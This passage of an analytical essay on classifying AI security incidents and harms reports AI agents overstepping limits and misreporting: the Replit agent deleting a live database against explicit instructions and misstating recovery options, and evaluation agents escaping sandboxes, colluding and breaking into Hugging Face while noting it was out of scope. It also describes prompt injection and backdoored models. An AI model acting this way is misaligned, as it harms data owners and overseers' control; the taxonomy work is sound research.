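Krsul identified a similar problem in an older scheme that classified software faults by the grammar of the program. Programmers can often correct a fault in more than one way, so its class was not unique until someone had issued a particular fix. The same reasoning suggests classifying an AI weakness by what the operator changed to stop the attack. The label would be "configuration" if the insurer blocked email to unknown addresses, and "implementation" if the programmers added a missing check. This rule should be more repeatable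 than asking who was at fault, but it only works once someone has published the fix, and a supplier may change several things at once.

A fix might also be further training alone, which none of the three classes describes well. MITRE's notes on AI weaknesses suggest a fourth class, since they mention that insecure behaviour can arise from "data-driven behaviors" as well as from design, insecure code and insecure configuration. Adding "learned behaviour" to the list would improve its coverage. It would also give coders another plausible answer for the insurance case, because the model had learned to follow instructions wherever it found them.

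### A design flaw or an inherent property

The argument for calling prompt injection a design flaw is that builders don't have to give a model that reads strangers' messages access to both confidential files and an outgoing channel. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without making language models immune to prompt injection in general, which suggests that at least some of these attacks depend on application features that can be fixed.

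Other vulnerabilities come from the way current models work. Ordinary software can usually keep commands separate from data. Cisco points out that the two are generally not distinct in AI systems, which makes weaknesses harder to identify and manage. For example, a database can store a customer's name without executing it, but a language model has no equally dependable way to read an email without being influenced by it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved and therefore need a common severity scale.

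*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, an article by the chipmaker and AI software developer NVIDIA, combines the two positions. It treats a model's susceptibility to manipulation as an inherent property, and locates the vulnerability in the application that fails to control access or detect malicious queries. The article compares this to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that let an attacker write the query, not with the database. Assigning a CVE number to the model would only restate that all models are open to a known kind of attack, and would give users nothing to fix.

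NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning its training data, because the weights are then a specific compromised file that users can identify and replace. The CVE rules similarly allow, but don't require, numbering authorities to treat tampered products as vulnerabilities. The CVE number for the sabotaged Amazon Q extension therefore depended partly on the numbering authority's discretion.

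The argument against numbering models is strongest for weaknesses common to all of them. If a jailbreak works on one downloadable model but not on its successor, a number could help users identify which file to replace. Such a case could meet two of the criteria in NVIDIA's own test, that the issue is unique to a model and that a number would help users fix it, even if the model was not poisoned. It would still have to violate a security property, so the dispute over content rules would remain.

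The choice makes a large difference to a dataset. Suppose it contains 60 prompt injection attacks on 20 applications that share no code:

| Treatment of prompt injection | Vulnerabilities in the dataset |
|---|---|
| A separate flaw in each application | 20 |
| One flaw common to all of them | 1 |
| An inherent property, not a vulnerability | 0 |

The 2024 CVE rules contain a criterion for choosing between the first two rows. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each faulty product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and they all share one number if there isn't. The two sides disagree about whether an application can use a language model securely on untrusted text. Numbering authorities have so far given separate numbers to GitLab, Strands and Copilot, which fits the view that each application has its own flaw.

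Calling every prompt injection a design flaw would make coders agree more often, but researchers would learn nothing from the label that they couldn't learn from the attack's technique. Leaving the field blank has the same drawback and makes these cases look like ones that nobody investigated. Two fields would be more informative, one for the model behaviour that the attacker exploited and one for the safeguard that was missing or failed. For the insurance case, these would be "followed an instruction in retrieved text" and "no restriction on outgoing email". Coders could fill in both without first deciding whether the behaviour counts as a flaw.

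### Causes marked "known" or "potential"

To apply any of these rules, the coder must know what went wrong, but people outside the company that runs a system seldom do. *Position* (2024) examines why established disclosure practices fit AI security poorly, and it lists protecting intellectual property in data and models among the unresolved problems of reporting.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) makes this uncertainty explicit. Pittaras and McGregor developed it for the AI Incident Database in their 2023 paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Annotators label what a system was meant to do, what technology it used and what technical causes led to its failure. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain it applies and "potential" if they think it likely but are less certain.

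In one of Pittaras and McGregor's examples, Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" post as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the reports. The annotator then infers the technology and the likely causes from earlier incidents with the same goal and from expert knowledge. The suggested causes are too little training data and a biased distribution of that data. The annotator links each label to a passage in the reports and explains the reasoning in a comment.

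Pittaras and McGregor reported results for the first 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. The annotators, who were researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise, marked 48.68 per cent of labels "known" and 51.32 per cent "potential". Incidents had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 causes.

These percentages probably make the causes look better established than they were. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were "known" and 49 were goals. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known. If all 49 goals were "known", only 99 of the other 255 labels, or 39 per cent, were. That figure includes technologies, which news reports sometimes name.

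The marker improves on a bare label because it lets a GMF user exclude uncertain causes from an analysis, and the linked passages let the user check the rest. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, sorts failures from more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups of "technical vulnerabilities" that range from problems with inputs to harms after deployment.

However, the marker records an annotator's confidence, not evidence about the cause. An annotator can mark a cause "known" even if the operator hasn't confirmed it. Two annotators with the same information may also differ in how certain they feel, so agreement on the marker needs to be tested too. Excluding every "potential" cause would favour incidents at companies that publish technical details, and these may not be typical.

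The method can also make annotators agree for the wrong reason. If the first few translation failures are labeled "distributional bias", annotators who consult them are more likely to choose that label for the next one. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels that others had assigned. This may improve the labels, but they would no longer be independent. To measure repeatability, at least some annotators would have to work without seeing earlier labels.

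A shared dataset could keep the marker and add a field for the basis for each attributed cause: the operator's own account, an official investigation, an outsider's reproduction of the failure, or inference from similar cases. Coders are more likely to agree on where a claim came from than on how confident they are in it. They should also be able to enter "cause unknown", since later users may count a guess labelled "potential" as a finding.

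## Effect: from breached systems to harmed people

An unrestricted email function explains how the insurance assistant could leak a customer's medical details, but not how the leak affected the customer. Hansman and Hunt's effect axis can't record that either, because its categories describe only computers and their data.

Most older security taxonomies have the same limit. *Classifying Cyber Events* (2019), a taxonomy from the University of Maryland, calls the impact on the target the key question for risk assessment. But it names only two earlier schemes that directly propose categories for the effect on the victim. One is Howard's, from which Hansman and Hunt took their effect categories.

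### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort effects by which of three properties an attack damages. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see information. Integrity means nobody changes data or a system's behaviour without permission. Availability means legitimate users can use the system when they need it. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center classifies cyberattacks on two axes, the property damaged and the mechanism of the attack.

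Hansman and Hunt's categories match the three properties only in part:

| Hansman and Hunt's effect | Property damaged | Example with a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of information | Confidentiality | An email makes an assistant send internal files to an outsider |
| Corruption of information | Integrity | An attacker plants false prices in a document store |
| Subversion | Integrity, and possibly all three | An attacker takes control of a coding agent and its access keys |
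| Theft of service | None clearly | Someone runs their own queries with a stolen access key |
| Another attack | Depends on that attack | A tampered plug-in installs a program that floods a server |

Availability has no row because Hansman and Hunt list denial of service as a vector. A coder can record denial of service as an effect only by entering it as a second attack, as with the Slammer worm's flood of traffic. Theft of service has a category, but it may not damage confidentiality, integrity or availability if the thief reads nobody's data and leaves enough capacity for other users.

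Coders could disagree about effects long before they had AI systems to classify. In AVOIDIT, Simmons and colleagues divide effects into operational impact, such as installed malware, and informational impact, which can be distortion, disruption, destruction, disclosure or discovery. They define disruption as a loss of service, usually from a denial-of-service attack. The Slammer worm was notorious for overwhelming networks, but they record its informational impact as "discovery" and "distort", where another coder would probably have chosen "disrupt".

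Many attacks on AI fit the three properties well. Kiribuchi and colleagues list eleven impacts of such attacks, and five of them are leaks, including leaks of the model, its training data and users' inputs. Some leaks are easy to overlook because the attacker doesn't copy a file. For example, if a developer trained a model on records of loan defaults, an attacker who can work out that someone's record was in the training data learns that the person defaulted on a loan.

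Corrupted output requires a slightly broader definition of integrity than Hansman and Hunt's "corruption of information". When a car's model misreads an altered stop sign, the stored data and the model's weights are intact, and only the output is wrong. In slides on NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, which covers this case. Kiribuchi and colleagues separate "model malfunction" from "internal data corruption", and a codebook should too, because only data corruption requires the operator to repair the data.

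An attacker can also send inputs that force the model to do far more computation than usual. If this makes other users wait, it has reduced availability. If the operator has spare capacity, the only consequence may be a larger bill, and coders will need a rule for whether that counts.

According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, prompt injection can lead to six of the eleven impacts, including leaked data and a compromised system. A coder therefore can't infer the effect from the technique.

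### Harm without a breach

Other cases involve harm to a person but no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability:

- A student gets a chatbot to write abusive messages about a classmate, then sends them.
- An employer's screening model gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.
- A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user takes it.
- A lonely user becomes dependent on a companion chatbot and stops seeing friends.

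Nobody stole data, tampered with a system or interrupted a service. Integrity covers unauthorised changes, so the wrong dose doesn't belong there, although a coder might file it there because the output was incorrect. If the category included every wrong answer, it would no longer separate sabotage from ordinary error. The companion chatbot is an even worse fit, since it may have worked exactly as its developer intended.

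NIST's separate category for misuse covers what the student did. Vassilev defines it as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its use. "Theft of service" would be the wrong label, because the student may have a paid account and the right to use the chatbot for other purposes.

However, the misuse label depends on the owner's restrictions. If the student had used a downloaded model with no restrictions, the messages and the harm to the classmate could have been identical, but the case would not have counted as misuse because there would have been nothing to circumvent. A count of misuse cases would therefore tend to include more from cautious providers than from permissive ones, even if people used both for the same purposes. NIST also lists misuse attacks for generative AI but not for predictive AI, so there is no obvious place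 for a case in which a man gets round the restrictions on a face recognition system to track a former partner.

Misuse is also a goal, whereas this axis should record what happened. Kiribuchi and colleagues list an impact called "safeguard bypass", which better describes the effect on the chatbot. That label applies whether the student sends the messages or deletes them, so the classmate's distress needs its own field.

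The misuse category leaves out the screening model, the wrong dose and the companion chatbot, because nobody circumvented a restriction in those cases. An organisation could add "discrimination", "false information" and "dependence" to its list of effects. Every case would then have a category, but some would have two, such as the student's messages, which would be both a safeguard bypass and abusive content.

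### The CSET harm framework

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, approach the problem from the other end. Their framework for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, begins with the harm and does not require a security breach. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give four elements that must all be present:

1. **An entity that experienced the harm.** This can be a person or an organisation, for example, or the natural environment.
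2. **A harm event or a harm issue.** The framework distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.
3. **A direct link to the system's behaviour.** A delivery robot that knocks someone over meets this condition. A robot that someone trips over while it is parked and switched off probably does not.
4. **An AI system.** The technology has to meet CSET's definition, which excludes some software that news reports call AI.

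The coder then decides whether the harm is tangible or intangible. CSET defines tangible harm as "observable, verifiable, and definitive". Sidhu and colleagues summarise this as a requirement for observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm can't be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. One kind of intangible harm is differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

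Whether a harm is tangible does not depend on whether it has occurred. A burn that a faulty robot might cause is a tangible harm even though it has not happened, and discrimination that has gone on for years can be intangible.

The insurance attack and the screening model show how the framework handles a technical attack and a social harm:

| Question | Insurance assistant | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
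| Which entity? | The customer whose file leaked | Women who applied for the job |
| What harm? | An outsider has the customer's medical details | Lower scores because of sex |
| What is the link? | The assistant emailed the file to the attacker | The model produced the scores |
| Which AI system? | The assistant | The screening model |
| Tangible or intangible? | Intangible, unless it leads to something like fraud | Intangible, although a lost job offer would be tangible |
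| Occurred or might occur? | Occurred | Occurred |

The same questions apply to both cases, although only one has an attacker. On Hansman and Hunt's axis, the insurance case would count as "disclosure of information", but no category would fit the screening model.

Some of the answers are still open to dispute. The leak looks observable and verifiable, because the insurer's email log can prove that the file reached an outsider. But it is intangible under the other half of CSET's definition, because the leak alone has no material effect on the customer. Requiring tangible harm to involve injury, loss or damage would make the leak intangible. If the attacker later uses the details to take out a loan in the customer's name, the coder can add the financial loss as a second, tangible harm.

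For the screening model, it is hard to decide whether a rejection is "directly linked" to the model. CSET's annotators record three levels of autonomy: a system may act with no simultaneous human oversight, act while a person watches and can override it, or make suggestions that a person chooses to follow. A screening model that gives scores to a recruiter is on the third level, which describes the recruiter's role but doesn't determine whether the link is direct. A practical rule would be to always treat the lower score as directly linked, and the rejection only when there is evidence that the recruiter relied on the score.

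Applying the four elements also changes the make-up of a collection. The charts on the AI Incident Database site give counts both for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm:

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
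| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |

The definition removes nearly half of the incidents in arts and entertainment but only two of the 16 in law enforcement. Someone who compared one organisation's incidents with another's AI harms could mistake this effect of the definition for a difference between the sectors.

Hoffmann and Frase avoided imposing a single interpretation of AI harm so that organisations could adapt the framework to their own analyses. This makes the framework easier to adopt, but two organisations using it can still disagree about which events count as AI harm. They would need to publish their definitions along with their labels.

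### Technical effect, harm and whether it was realised

A dataset that covers both attacks and accidents should split the effect axis into three fields: the technical effect on the system, the harm to people or organisations, and whether that harm occurred.

| Case | Technical effect | Harm | Was the harm realised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance assistant | Disclosure of information | Loss of the customer's privacy | Yes |
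| Abusive messages | Safeguard bypass | Distress to the classmate | Yes |
| Wrong dose | None | Injury to the user | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Disclosure of information | Loss of an organisation's confidential data | No, only possible |

The main objection to recording technical effect and harm separately is that it creates more work and some repetition. "Disclosure of information" and "loss of privacy" describe the same leak, and a hurried coder may derive one from the other. But either can occur without the other. The wrong dose causes harm with no technical effect, while a leak of test data harms no one. A single field would need a separate category for each combination. Organisations that handle only security reports could enter "not assessed" for harm, which is more useful to others than a guess.

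EchoLeak is a good test of the three fields because it was a demonstration with no known victim. On Hansman and Hunt's axis it gets the same label, disclosure, as a real theft of a company's files. A collection of 50 such demonstrations and no thefts would therefore be counted as 50 disclosures.

The CSET framework distinguishes possible from actual harm, but EchoLeak raises a difficulty with its first element. One coder could name every organisation that used Copilot before Microsoft fixed the flaw, because all of them were at risk, and record a harm issue. Another could object that no entity had experienced anything and conclude that the case isn't AI harm. With three fields, neither coder has to identify a victim. They can record the harm the attack could have caused and mark it as possible.

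The "realised" field should apply only to the harm. Researchers who extract dummy files from their own test account cause a real disclosure but harm nobody. If coders applied the field to the technical effect too, one might enter "yes" because the exploit worked and another "no" because it had no victims.

CSET's annotators also record whether an event was a test or demonstration, whether developers, producers or researchers, rather than users, ran it, and whether the conditions were controlled or operational. These questions help separate experiments from ordinary use, but they fit EchoLeak awkwardly. CSET describes operational testing as happening before end users deploy the system, and companies were already using Copilot. A dataset of attacks would need an additional answer option, such as "security research on a deployed system".

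An incident with no known victim may still have harmed someone. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that, without legislation and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge harms that could expose them to legal or financial trouble. Victims may also not know that an assistant leaked their data. The record should therefore include who looked for victims and when, so that another coder can judge how likely it is that a victim was missed and update the entry if one comes forward.

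### Severity

A field that records only whether harm occurred does not distinguish one embarrassing email from a thousand injuries. Severity has to be judged separately, on an ordered scale such as minor, serious and critical. EchoLeak can be rated only on the harm it could have caused, while the wrong dose can be rated on the harm it did cause. Potential and actual severity belong in separate columns, because otherwise an alarming demonstration may look worse than an accident that put someone in hospital.

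To judge severity, a coder needs to know how many people the event affected, how badly, for how long, and whether the damage was reversible. In the insurance case, it matters whether the attacker obtained one file or 10,000, and whether the attacker deleted or published them. The type of information also matters, because a customer can change a leaked password but can't make a diagnosis secret again.

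News reports often omit such facts. If a reporter writes only that an assistant leaked "customer records", one coder may assume a handful and choose "minor", while another assumes thousands and chooses "critical". A more detailed definition of "critical" would not help them, because they agree about what happened but have guessed different numbers of records.

MIT publishes analyses that use a language model to score the severity of harm in incidents from the AI Incident Database across ten categories. Scoring each category separately avoids weighing an injury against a financial loss on one scale. But the same score can come from a full investigation or a short, vague report. MIT warns that the underlying reports vary in quality, reliability and depth of detail, and advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

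Harm spread thinly across many people is hard to score even when the facts are complete. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm from one model that affects many people. Suppose the screening model lowers the chance of an interview by two percentage points for each of 10,000 women. About 200 interviews would be lost, but no applicant could tell whether she would have had one. A coder may rate this harm "minor" based on the average effect on each woman or "serious" based on the total, so the codebook has to specify which to use.

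The taxonomy also needs a rule for how far to follow the consequences. Someone might lose a job because of a leaked diagnosis, and losing the job might lead to illness. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* notes that separating a technology's primary, secondary and tertiary impacts is harder than it first appears. Coders could record only the consequences that a source documents, but they would then underrate harms that take years to appear.

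Organisations would do better to store the facts behind a severity score than the score alone. A record could have fields for the number of people affected, injuries, financial loss, duration and whether the harm was reversible, each with "unknown" as an option. Anyone could then calculate severity under a published rule, or apply a legal threshold such as the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". If too many of these fields are unknown, the severity should be recorded as unknown. Researchers who exclude such records should report how many they excluded, because incidents with enough detail to score are unlikely to be typical.

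## Incidents with no outside attacker

The dangerous dose and the biased screening model harmed people without an attack. Each of Hansman and Hunt's four axes covers part of what an attacker does, but many AI incidents have no attacker. Instead, someone makes an error, the system's own user misuses it, or an agent does something nobody asked for. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures with no adversary among the 487 records in their registry.

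### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that restoring an earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

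| Axis | Label for the Replit deletion | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | None | Empty |
| Target | SaaStr's production database | Forced |
| Vulnerability | Design: the agent could reach live data while developing | Forced |
| Effect | Corruption of information | Good |

The vector is empty because the agent already had access to the database. Under Hansman and Hunt's rule, a coder would then classify the incident by its main behaviour. The coder might choose "denial of service", because the data became unavailable, or "Trojan", because a trusted program did something destructive. Either label would add an accident to the count of attacks.

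The target axis requires a product and version, but the database software was not at fault in this incident, and the entry can list only one company's data as the target.

The vulnerability label depends on the remedy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which suggests a design flaw, but nobody exploited it. A field for the missing safeguard, suggested earlier for prompt injection, suits this case better because a safeguard can be missing with or without an attacker.

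Destroying data counts as corruption of information, so the effect axis covers the deletion. The axis has no category for the agent's incorrect statement about recovery or for the fabricated data that OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also mentions. The machine-written explanation on that page describes the data loss as permanent, which is wrong if Fortune's account is right. A coder who relied on that explanation would probably rate the harm too severely.

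A similar deletion happened nine months later. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage. The four labels would be almost the same as for Replit. But the OECD's summary attributes the PocketOS deletion to a misread routine task, whereas the Replit agent acted against explicit instructions. None of the four axes records this difference, which would matter to someone trying to prevent a third case.

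### Four roles for an AI system

Part of the problem is that "AI incident" covers events in which the AI system plays very different parts:

| Role of the AI system | Case |
|---|---|
| Target of an attack | EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Tool of a human attacker | An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations |
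| Actor in its own right | The Replit deletion |
| Source of output on which a person acted | *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented |

Hansman and Hunt's axes suit EchoLeak best. They can also describe the espionage campaign, but only as a set of ordinary break-ins, because no axis records the attackers' use of AI. The invented court decisions don't fit at all.

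The causal-role field in Kumar and colleagues' registry covers only three of these roles: the target, the actor and the source of output. Its fourth value, "elicitation only", applies to just two records. The field has no value for a human attacker's tool, so a coder would probably enter the espionage campaign as "agent acted", since Claude Code carried out much of the work. That label would be accurate, but it wouldn't distinguish the campaign from the Replit deletion, which nobody wanted.

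A system can also have more than one role in the same event. In EchoLeak, Copilot was the target, but it also retrieved the confidential data and wrote the web address that sent it out. Kumar and colleagues, whose registry allows only one role per record, flagged the choice as debatable in 113 records, or 23 per cent. Letting coders enter several roles would remove the doubt in cases where more than one role is correct, though some doubt would remain under any rule.

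### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. It ran in isolated virtual computers (sandboxes) that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in a software package store, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran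 on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Hugging Face published its own account before it knew any of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It contains enough to fill in all four axes, and the later technical report from OpenAI mostly adds detail:

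| Axis | From Hugging Face's account of 16 July | Added by OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | A malicious dataset that Hugging Face's servers processed | Exposed user credentials with permission to upload |
| Target | A data-processing server, then several internal clusters | 41 of the servers that process datasets |
| Vulnerability | Two flaws that let a dataset run code | A flaw that disclosed files, and another that let the agents run commands |
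| Effect | Disclosure of internal datasets and credentials; subversion of servers | Four private code repositories downloaded; administrator-level access to a cluster |

The original vector categories fit a malicious dataset poorly, as they did EchoLeak's email, and coders might disagree about how to describe the first flaw. The axes still describe the intrusion reasonably well from the victim's side.

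The labels would be the same if a criminal gang had sent the agents. Hugging Face wrote about an "attacker" and could not tell whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloaded one. OpenAI's announcement completely changed the public understanding of the event, but a coder would not have needed to change any labels. The four axes do not record who the attacker was, whether anyone intended the break-in, or that it began in an evaluation.

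A response team can manage without this information, since Hugging Face had to close the same flaws and replace the same credentials whoever was responsible. It matters much more in a collection of AI incidents. A search for harm caused by AI systems should find this case, but a search for attacks on deployed models should not, because the agents attacked conventional servers. Both searches need a field for the AI system's role to be reliable.

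### Actor and action in VERIS

One security scheme, VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), already covers accidents. It grew out of the telecommunications company Verizon's work on data breaches. It records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and which attribute of that asset they damaged. The attributes are essentially confidentiality, integrity and availability. The possible actions include misuse and error as well as hacking, malware and social engineering.

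| VERIS question | Replit deletion | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Internal or partner | External |
| Action | Error or misuse | Hacking; malware |
| Asset | Database | Servers |
| Attribute | Availability; integrity | Confidentiality; integrity |

VERIS solves most of the coverage problem for these two cases because no cell is empty and a coder can enter the Replit deletion without treating it as an attack. Two coders could still fill in the Replit column differently.

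VERIS classifies actors by their relationship to the victim. This works well for people and organisations, but the Replit agent could be internal, because it was working for Lemkin with access he had given it, or a partner, because another company supplied and ran it. The AI Incident Database has a similar difficulty. Its record of the case lists "Replit AI agent" both among the parties that allegedly developed and deployed the system and among the systems implicated. A separate field for actor type, with "AI system" as one value, would let coders record both the agent and the responsible company.

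The action is harder to classify. In VERIS, misuse means using entrusted access in a way the organisation did not intend, and error means doing something incorrectly or inadvertently. Lemkin's instructions suggest misuse. But if the agent had lost track of those instructions, as language models sometimes do in long sessions, error would be the better label, and few coders could find out whether that had happened.

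A codebook could avoid the question by having coders choose "misuse" if an explicit instruction prohibited the action and "error" if none did. The Replit deletion would then be misuse, and the PocketOS deletion would be an error, going by the OECD's summary. The labels would mean something slightly different from what they mean for employees, but two coders with the same chat log should usually agree.

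VERIS still covers only security incidents, so it has no place for the wrong dose or the biased screening model.

### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository does cover those cases. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it was conceived for risks, but MIT now also uses it to classify incidents. It asks three questions:

- **Entity.** Did a human or an AI system cause the harm?
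- **Intent.** Was the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
- **Timing.** Did it happen before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" category for cases that are unclear or fit neither answer. The wrong dose would be "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", and the abusive messages a student sent to a classmate would be "human, intentional, post-deployment".

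The espionage campaign would get the same three labels as the student's messages, although the two have almost nothing else in common. The taxonomy has no fields for the route, the technique or the system attacked, so it can supplement an attack scheme but not replace it.

The Hugging Face case is hard to classify by timing. The research model was never intended for release, which suggests "pre-deployment". GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the version that customers used. "Pre-deployment" also implies that the event was confined to a laboratory, when it reached another company's live systems. CSET's distinction between controlled and operational tests is hard to apply for the same reason, because the test began under controlled conditions and ended under operational ones.

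Two fields would be clearer than one. The first would record where the event began (training, evaluation, internal use or public use), and the second would record where its effects occurred. For the Hugging Face incident, these would be "evaluation" and "another organisation's live systems".

The distinction can have legal consequences. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents. One type is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes this behaviour when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit the exploitation of assigned programs, not deception or attacks on other companies. To help someone apply such an exception, a taxonomy would need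 to record what the evaluation was for as well as the fact that the incident happened during one.

### Whose intent?

The accounts of the Hugging Face break-in seem to disagree about intent. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that searched for credentials, shared ways of breaking in, and continued although they described the attack as out of scope in their reasoning. One coder could therefore enter "unintentional" and another "intentional", and both would have a good source.

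OpenAI means that the company did not want the break-in, whereas Wijk and colleagues are writing about the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Under MIT's definition, the label should be "AI, intentional", because gaining access to Hugging Face was the expected outcome of the agents' pursuit of a goal. Applying that definition doesn't require deciding whether an AI system has intentions in the way a person does.

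What the goal was is less certain. The first announcement, by OpenAI (2026), said that the models had set out to obtain test solutions. But many agents already had a way to work out the answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them, so they wanted to learn how it worked. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

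| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |

In the same analysis, the scorer was labelled the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail and consider the boundary between the two motives ambiguous. None of the reasons in the table is a wish to harm Hugging Face. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete the company's servers, but kept using the stolen access.

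The evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task is stronger. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another described the intrusion as "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues often found such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and also found an agent that refused to take part.

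A single "intent" field can't hold all this. It would be better to ask coders three narrower questions:

1. Did anyone direct the harmful action, and if so, was it the operator, a user, an outsider or another AI system?
2. Did an instruction or a rule prohibit it?
3. Is there a record of the system's reasoning that shows it recognised the prohibition?

For most of the Hugging Face agents, the answer to the first question would be "nobody" or "another AI system". The answer to the second would be "yes", because the instructions allowed agents to use only a specified flaw in their assigned program. The answer to the third would be "yes" for some agents and "unknown" for the rest.

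In most other incidents, the third answer will be "unknown" throughout. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to analyse them. They still had to rely on AI analysts that made errors, and at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale tampering by the agents. Coders working from news reports have no comparable evidence or resources. In the Replit case, Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its statement about recovery or was unaware of the options. The OECD's summary nevertheless attributes a motive to the agent, saying that it fabricated data "to cover up the error".

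A model's written reasoning, when available, may omit some of what influences its actions, so it is not conclusive evidence of intent. But coders can agree more easily on whether a transcript contains a particular statement than on what an agent intended.

### Autonomy as a separate field

Autonomy is easier to establish from outside than intent is. Hugging Face did not know who had started the campaign or why, but it concluded from the pattern of more than 17,000 recorded actions that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole campaign. It could have filled in an autonomy field on 16 July and left intent as "unknown".

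The taxonomy should record how closely people supervised an AI separately from whether anyone intended what it did, because neither determines the other. The agents in the espionage campaign worked with little supervision, but people had chosen the targets. The Replit agent received frequent instructions from its user and still did something the user had prohibited.

Kumar and colleagues sort systems into assistants, copilots that need approval, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous ones. Among records in which a generative system acted, 8 per cent of those for assistants and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous systems involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that autonomy makes systems several times more dangerous, because the groups contain different mixes of research demonstrations and real events. The copilot group, for example, has only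 one attack seen in real use and one accidental failure.

These labels also describe a product in general, while an incident depends on how someone had set the product up. After the deletion, Replit announced a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. The product would have the same autonomy label in either mode. Coders should therefore record whether a person had to approve the harmful action before it took effect.

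### One extended scheme or two linked ones

An organisation could fix the attack scheme by adding fields for the actor, the AI system's role, the human direction and the setting, and by allowing "none" as a vector. Old records would remain valid, and researchers would have all the attacks and incidents in one table. VERIS is evidence that a single scheme can cover both attacks and errors.

The drawback is that some fields would change meaning. "Target" would sometimes mean what an attacker aimed at and sometimes what an accident damaged. For the biased screening model, a coder would have to enter "none" for the vector, the vulnerability and the technical effect. Unless every coder distinguished "none" from "unknown", an accident with no vector would look the same as an attack with an undiscovered vector.

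The alternative is to give every event an incident record and add an attack record only if there was an attack. The incident record would hold the AI system's role, human direction, autonomy, setting and harm. The attack record would hold the route, technique, target, vulnerability and technical effect.

| Case | Incident record | Linked attack records |
|---|---|---|
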